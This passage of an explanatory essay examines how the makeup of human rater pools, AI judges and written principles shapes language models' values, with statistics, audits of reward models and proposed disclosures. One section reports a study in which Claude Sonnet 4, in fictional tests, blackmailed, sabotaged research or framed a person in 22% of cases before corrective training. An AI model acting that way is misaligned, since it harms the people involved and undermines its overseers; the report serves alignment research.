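Even perfect weights would do little for a small group. Say that a religious minority makes up 2% of the population, and 90% of its members prefer answer A, compared with 40% of everyone else. If the rater pool contains nobody from the minority, the estimated share for A is 40%. With the minority at its correct weight, it is

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.41.

The correction changes the figure by one percentage point, and a chatbot trained on either figure will favor B. Leaving out a 2% group creates a composition gap of 0.02. The change in the overall figure is that gap multiplied by the preference gap, which can't exceed 1, so it is at most two points. A change that small can alter the majority's choice only when opinion is almost evenly divided.

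*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) reports the same problem in training. When one group supplied most of the data, a single reward model fitted the majority's preferences and predicted the minority's poorly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that ordinary training reduces disagreement to the majority's view.

Quotas don't help much either. A proportional panel of 145 would include about three members of a 2% minority. Even if all three chose the same answer, the 95% interval for the share of the whole minority who would choose it would run from 29% to 100%. A group that makes up less than about 0.7% of the population is due less than one seat. A group without its own quota gets however many seats the lottery produces. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), which proposes choosing with equal probability among all the panels that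 meet the quotas, raises the question of how much representation such groups should have.

### Recruiting more of a small group than its share

Trial researchers can study a drug's average effect and its effect in a small group as separate questions. To study the small group, they oversample it, which means recruiting more of its members than its share of patients would call for. They then estimate the drug's effect in those members alone, which is called a subgroup analysis. For the overall result, they weight the group back down to its true share of patients.

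A developer could do the same with raters and would lose little precision. The table compares two ways of recruiting 1,000 raters when the minority is 2% of the population. The margins of error are for a question that splits people evenly.

| | Proportional recruitment | Oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| Raters from the minority | 20 | 200 |
| Other raters | 980 | 800 |
| Margin of error for the minority | 22 points | 7 points |
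| Margin of error for the whole population, after weighting | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |

Some subgroups will appear to differ by chance. Careful researchers therefore choose the groups before seeing the results and test whether the effect differs between groups, rather than whether it is significant in one of them.

Better information about the minority won't change the chatbot, however, if the developer still trains it on the population average. *MaxMin-RLHF* proposes a different objective. The developer fits a separate reward model for each group, then trains the chatbot to raise the average score of whichever group is worst off:

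$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x, y)\big]$$

Here π is the chatbot, r_g is the reward model for group g, and the average is over prompts x and the chatbot's answers y. The full version keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

This objective also depends on having enough data from the minority. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested it on generated film reviews, with a majority that liked positive reviews and a minority that liked concise ones. The minority didn't come close to parity until it made up about 20% of the raters. Below that share, the chatbot was trained with a reward model that estimated the minority's preferences too inaccurately.

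The 20% figure comes from one small experiment and isn't a general threshold. In the theory that Mukherjee and colleagues use, the error bound for a group is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records the group supplies. Raising a group's share from 2% to 20% of a dataset of fixed size would therefore cut the bound by a factor of about three. Collecting ten times as much data from everybody would do the same for the minority but cost far more, which is a strong argument for oversampling.

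Mukherjee and colleagues' own method makes better use of the same records. It uses everyone's data to learn the tastes that groups share, and the minority's records only to learn how the minority differs. In their experiments, this improved win rates by up to 20% over the separate reward models.

Oversampling and separate reward models still leave the developer to decide how much influence each group should have. Halpern and colleagues would keep several reward functions instead of one, to preserve disagreement among raters during training. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a jury that votes. In its experiments with PRISM and simulated raters, both the jury's membership and the voting rule can substantially change the outcome, especially when the jurors disagree.

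The worst-off rule can give a small group a lot of influence. Suppose 98% of people give answer A one point and answer B none, and the other 2% do the reverse. Averaging leads the chatbot to give A every time, while the worst-off rule leads it to give each answer half the time, so the 2% have as much influence as everyone else combined. That could be reasonable for deciding how a chatbot should describe the minority's religion, but it would be hard to justify for deciding how long a recipe should be.

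## Reward models and written principles: how much of a model's values comes from raters

Reweighting raters is worthwhile only if a skewed pool changes the finished chatbot. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is well-known evidence that it does. The paper compared language models' answers with American opinion polls and found that OpenAI's feedback-trained models leaned toward the views of liberal, educated and well-paid people.

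### Language models and opinion polls

The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They compared these probabilities with the answers of American adults as a whole and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

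For a question with N answers in order, such as "a great deal" down to "not at all", the match between a model and a group is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}.$$

Here W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's probability would have to move to reproduce the group's answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives average scores for davinci, which OpenAI had only pretrained, and text-davinci-003, which it had also trained on human feedback.

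| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The feedback-trained model matched every group less well, but its match with conservatives and poorer people fell furthest.

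Part of the general fall comes from the model's certainty. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one answer a probability above 99%, which greatly lowers its score on this measure. Suppose a group's answers to a four-point question divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that always gives the group's most common answer scores 0.67, while one that picks among the four answers at random scores 0.83. This may be why ada, one of the smallest models tested, had the highest score for every ideological and income group.

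The answers that text-davinci-003 settled on were close to the most common ones among liberals and moderates, so its certainty doesn't explain its political tilt. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups it matched best resemble the raters in OpenAI's InstructGPT survey, who were mostly young and had degrees. They add that this doesn't prove the raters caused the tilt, because OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for the models it sold.

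There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so the table doesn't show one model before and after feedback. OpenAI also chose the prompts and wrote the raters' instructions. AI21's feedback-trained model kept roughly the same pattern as the pretrained ones, so human feedback doesn't always push a model in a liberal direction. People aged 65 and over matched poorly with all nine models, including those trained without human feedback, so the absence of raters that age in InstructGPT's survey can't be the whole explanation.

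### Auditing reward models against PRISM

A reward model is closer to the raters than a finished chatbot is, so it should be a better place to look for their influence. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine public reward models on PRISM. For each pair of answers that a PRISM rater had scored, they checked whether the reward model ranked the two in the same order. The agreement rate α(g) is the share of group g's pairs on which it did, and the disparity for a trait is the largest difference between any two groups:

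$$\Delta = \max_{g,h}\,|\alpha(g) - \alpha(h)|$$

| Trait | Disparity across the nine reward models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 |

The measure exaggerates differences for traits with many small groups. Suppose ten groups truly agreed with a reward model equally often, and each measured rate had a standard error of two points. The highest and lowest rates would still differ by about six points on average, compared with about two points for two groups. PRISM has ten or so religious categories, one of which contains five Hindus, so religion was always likely to rank first. The result for ethnicity is more convincing because it was statistically significant for all nine models.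 But the test counts every pair of answers as separate evidence, although each rater supplied dozens of pairs.

PRISM's raters also wrote their own prompts, so a reward model may agree less often with one group because that group asked about harder subjects or happened to see answers of similar quality. The best evidence that training data matter comes from two reward models built on the same base model. Their disparities were 14.9 and 9.9 points by religion, and 8.1 and 5.1 points by location. But their datasets differed in prompts and answers as well as in judgments.

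In a second test, GPT-4o answered controversial questions in the name of each group, and a reward model scored the answers. Answers in the name of non-religious people averaged −6.33 and those in the name of Muslims −7.08. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.75 means the non-religious answer would be preferred about 68% of the time. No Muslim wrote or judged any of these answers, so the lower score could reflect how GPT-4o portrays Muslims.

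Li and colleagues also propose a repair, which they call FaRM. It retrains the reward model to give equal scores to answers a and b written in the names of different groups, while limiting how far its parameters θ move from their original values θ₀:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,a) - r(x,b))^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$$

In a three-billion-parameter reward model, this cut the average disparity across the nine traits from 5.5 points to 3.1. It also lowered accuracy on a standard test, from 92.7 to 87.5 for safety and from 84.9 to 73.9 for difficult conversations.

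Disparity can fall because a reward model gets worse. If a model agrees with one group 66% of the time and another 60% of the time, replacing half its rankings with coin flips lowers the rates to 58% and 55%. This halves the disparity but leaves both groups worse off. The researchers say that agreement improved for groups the reward model had previously served badly, but an auditor should ask for each group's rate as well as the disparity. The method also teaches a reward model to be indifferent between viewpoints, which is different from learning what the missing raters would have chosen.

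### A second audit points the other way

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied the polling method to seven reward models. The study had each model score every possible answer to 493 of the Pew questions, then converted the scores into probabilities. The ranking of groups by how closely the models matched them was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. Southerners and people with less formal education were among the best matched. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in OpenAI's feedback-trained models and closer to the pattern in models trained without human feedback.

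The measure may again be partly responsible for the ranking. If a reward model's scores barely distinguish between the answers, the probabilities computed from those scores are nearly equal and best match groups whose opinions are divided. This would explain why very liberal and very conservative people both ranked near the bottom, which a political tilt could not explain.

The shared order is also weak evidence about raters, because the seven models didn't share a rater pool. One of them, Starling, learned from rankings made by GPT-4. When reward models trained on judgments from different people, or from an AI model, favor the same groups, the cause is more likely something they share, such as similar pretraining text or the test itself.

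### Training the same model on different people

To isolate the raters' effect, researchers have to train copies of one model on different groups' judgments and keep everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came close to this with real people. They recruited 1,095 adults in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. The answers all came from the same set of 1,761.

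The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups, and GPT-4o mini scored the results.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference after training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 3.5 lower with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 4.9 higher with liberals' ratings |
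| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | 4.6 higher with White participants' ratings |

The raters' background affected the models only slightly. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points compared with no training, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings.

These small effects could be due to chance. The direction was similar across all seven models, but every comparison used the same two sets of ratings, so the seven models aren't seven separate samples of women and men. Researchers could estimate how much difference chance produces by splitting the women's ratings at random, training a model on each half, and comparing the two models.

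The scoring wasn't neutral either. Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the groups seem to have applied different standards. GPT-4o mini may score a model trained on Black participants' ratings as less emotionally aware, while Black users may find it more so. The study can't rule this out because no participants judged the trained models.

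Earlier experiments either simulated raters or changed more than who the raters were. PAIR used invented raters, and DemPO's groups of real raters differed in size as well as composition. Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects, but their judge was GPT-4o, which applied one assigned value in every judgment. Real groups overlap, and their members disagree. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, ratings of the same answer differed 85% of the time. Replacing one real group with another therefore changes the training signal much less than replacing a judge that applies only one value with a judge that applies only a different one.

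### Other sources of the same skew

A model could lean toward the views of educated liberals even if its raters were a perfect sample of the public, so each possible cause of that lean needs its own experiment.

| Possible source | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Raters | Train on different groups' judgments of the same answers |
| Instructions to raters | Give similar raters different instructions |
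| Base model and pretraining text | Test several base models, then train them all on the same preference data |
| Developer's other choices | Change the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement or the algorithm, and keep the same raters |

The experiment with American and German raters also tested some of the developer's choices. Using all the toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points. Keeping only the majority verdict on each answer lowered it by 16 points, and keeping only unanimous verdicts lowered it by 4. Having fewer records could explain some of the gap, but averaging the ratings also left one label per answer and still lowered toxicity by 23 points. A developer could therefore recruit an ideal pool and lose much of the benefit by taking a majority vote. Replacing the five-point scale with a yes-or-no question made the reduction about 4 points smaller, slightly more than the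 difference between women's and men's ratings.

The effect of instructions is harder to assess because developers rarely publish results for different versions of them. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness during training. Even a representative pool of raters would have passed that priority on to the model if they had followed the instruction.

Training a model for a population also does not necessarily bring it closer to that population. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' answers with people's survey answers before and after cultural fine-tuning. German fine-tuning improved the match with Germany in 18 of 48 comparisons, and Mexican fine-tuning improved the match with Mexico in 18 of 48.

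### When an AI model does the rating

Raters may matter less than they did in 2022, because developers now write down how a model should behave and use AI models to produce training examples and judge answers. In AI feedback, a language model picks which of two answers better follows a written principle. Developers then train on that choice as they would on a person's. If the values come from a document and a machine applies them, a skewed rater pool has fewer ways to affect the result.

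Anthropic's experiments support this objection. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In fictional tests where Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, it did such things 22% of the time. The researchers had Claude write conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude then rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

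Training on these conversations cut the rate to about 1%. Without the final rewriting step, the rate was 19%, so most of the improvement depended on an AI model comparing its own text with a written document. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

The study also adds evidence that some of a model's values come from pretraining text. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, some of it from science fiction.

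But these tests involve blackmail and sabotage, which almost everyone condemns, so even a badly skewed rater pool would cause little error. The experiments don't show how much raters still influence answers about abortion or what a chatbot says to someone who is grieving.

Anthropic had not stopped using human preferences either. The researchers used the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF process to select training examples, and it did worse than an AI judge with written instructions. They believe the reward model was poorly calibrated for these situations. They also say that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning. Anthropic's system card from September 2026 still lists preference selection among its crowd workers' tasks.

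OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is its Model Spec. In October 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values for the model: serving what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, leaving people in charge of their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The update also removed much of the detailed style guidance. With fewer specific rules, more depends on the model's judgment, and therefore on the training that shaped it.

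The Spec is also an imperfect guide to how the models behave. The Chinese news site ifeng, citing Reuters, reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

### Who writes the principles, and who trained the judge

Written principles have authors, and an auditor can ask the same questions about those authors as about raters. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people, several Claude models and "many other contributors". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes its Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users can direct its models. InstructGPT's 40 raters were a larger and more varied group than those who write such documents.

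Principles written by a small group are easier to challenge than the preferences of a small rater pool, because anyone can read a principle and object to it, while the values implied by 50,000 preference pairs are hard to identify. The public can also help write the principles, as Huang and colleagues showed with their public constitution.

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries for their views on its Spec, in a study described in *Collective alignment* (2025). Roughly a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Participants saw between five and 20 prompts on subjective matters and ranked four answers to each. To make the answers differ, OpenAI generated three to cover different realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o.

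To find out whether people agreed with the Spec, the researchers had a reasoning model read it and rank the same answers. The participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes proposed in response, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask the participants whether the new wording expressed what they had meant.

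People can agree with the ranker 80% of the time on average and still seriously disagree with it on some comparisons. For example, 85% agreement on nine tenths of the comparisons and 35% on the remaining tenth averages 80%.

A more basic problem is that the ranker's agreement with the public could come from either the Spec or earlier raters. OpenAI says the model had already been trained with data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. OpenAI could separate the two by having the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec. If agreement fell from 80% to 55%, the agreement would come mostly from the Spec. If it fell only to 77%, the study would mainly have compared new raters with earlier ones.

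A skew in the early rater pools could survive in current models because raters' choices train one model, which then judges the answers used to train the next. If each generation passed on half of the 16-point error from the pool with too many young raters, two points would remain after three generations. If each passed on 90%, almost 12 would remain. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, because developers don't publish which models judged which data or what those models were trained on.

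An AI judge can also pass on a skew more consistently than human raters do. Raters who lean the same way on average still disagree about individual answers, while one model with one set of instructions tends to make the same choice every time. A million of its judgments on a question the principles leave open may contain little more information than one rater's opinion.

Telling the judge to imagine a different rater doesn't reliably solve this. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared 11 models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, giving a model a demographic profile moved its ratings closer to those of the group described, whichever group it was. After tuning, profiles still moved ratings closer to those of White people and men. But they moved ratings, mainly of offensiveness, further from those of Black people, Asian people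 and women, who are often the groups a developer would most want to simulate.

### What a developer would have to disclose

To measure how much raters still contribute, an auditor would need information about the judge and the principles as well as the rater pool:

1. The share of training judgments that came from people, from AI models and from automatic checks such as mathematical solutions, with separate figures for disputed subjects.
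2. The name of each AI judge, the instructions it read, and a summary of whose preferences had gone into its own training.
3. A random sample of the AI judge's decisions, so that a recruited sample of people could judge the same answers.
4. The model's answers to a fixed set of disputed questions after each stage of training.
5. The people who drafted the principles, the people they consulted, and the proposals they rejected, with reasons.

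Comparing the model's answers after each training stage would show where a lean first appears. Suppose a model takes one side of a dispute in 50% of its answers after pretraining, 52% after training on written principles and 63% after preference training. Preference training accounts for most of the shift, but the cause could be the raters, their instructions or the AI judge.

The developer would then have to repeat that stage with the human judgments reweighted to match the target population and a new AI judge trained on the reweighted data. If the figure were 57%, the makeup of the rater pool would account for about six of the 11 points. Repeating the stage a few times with different random samples of raters would show how much of that was chance. This would be expensive on a frontier model, but the developer could use a smaller model trained in the same way. An outside auditor could choose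 the questions.
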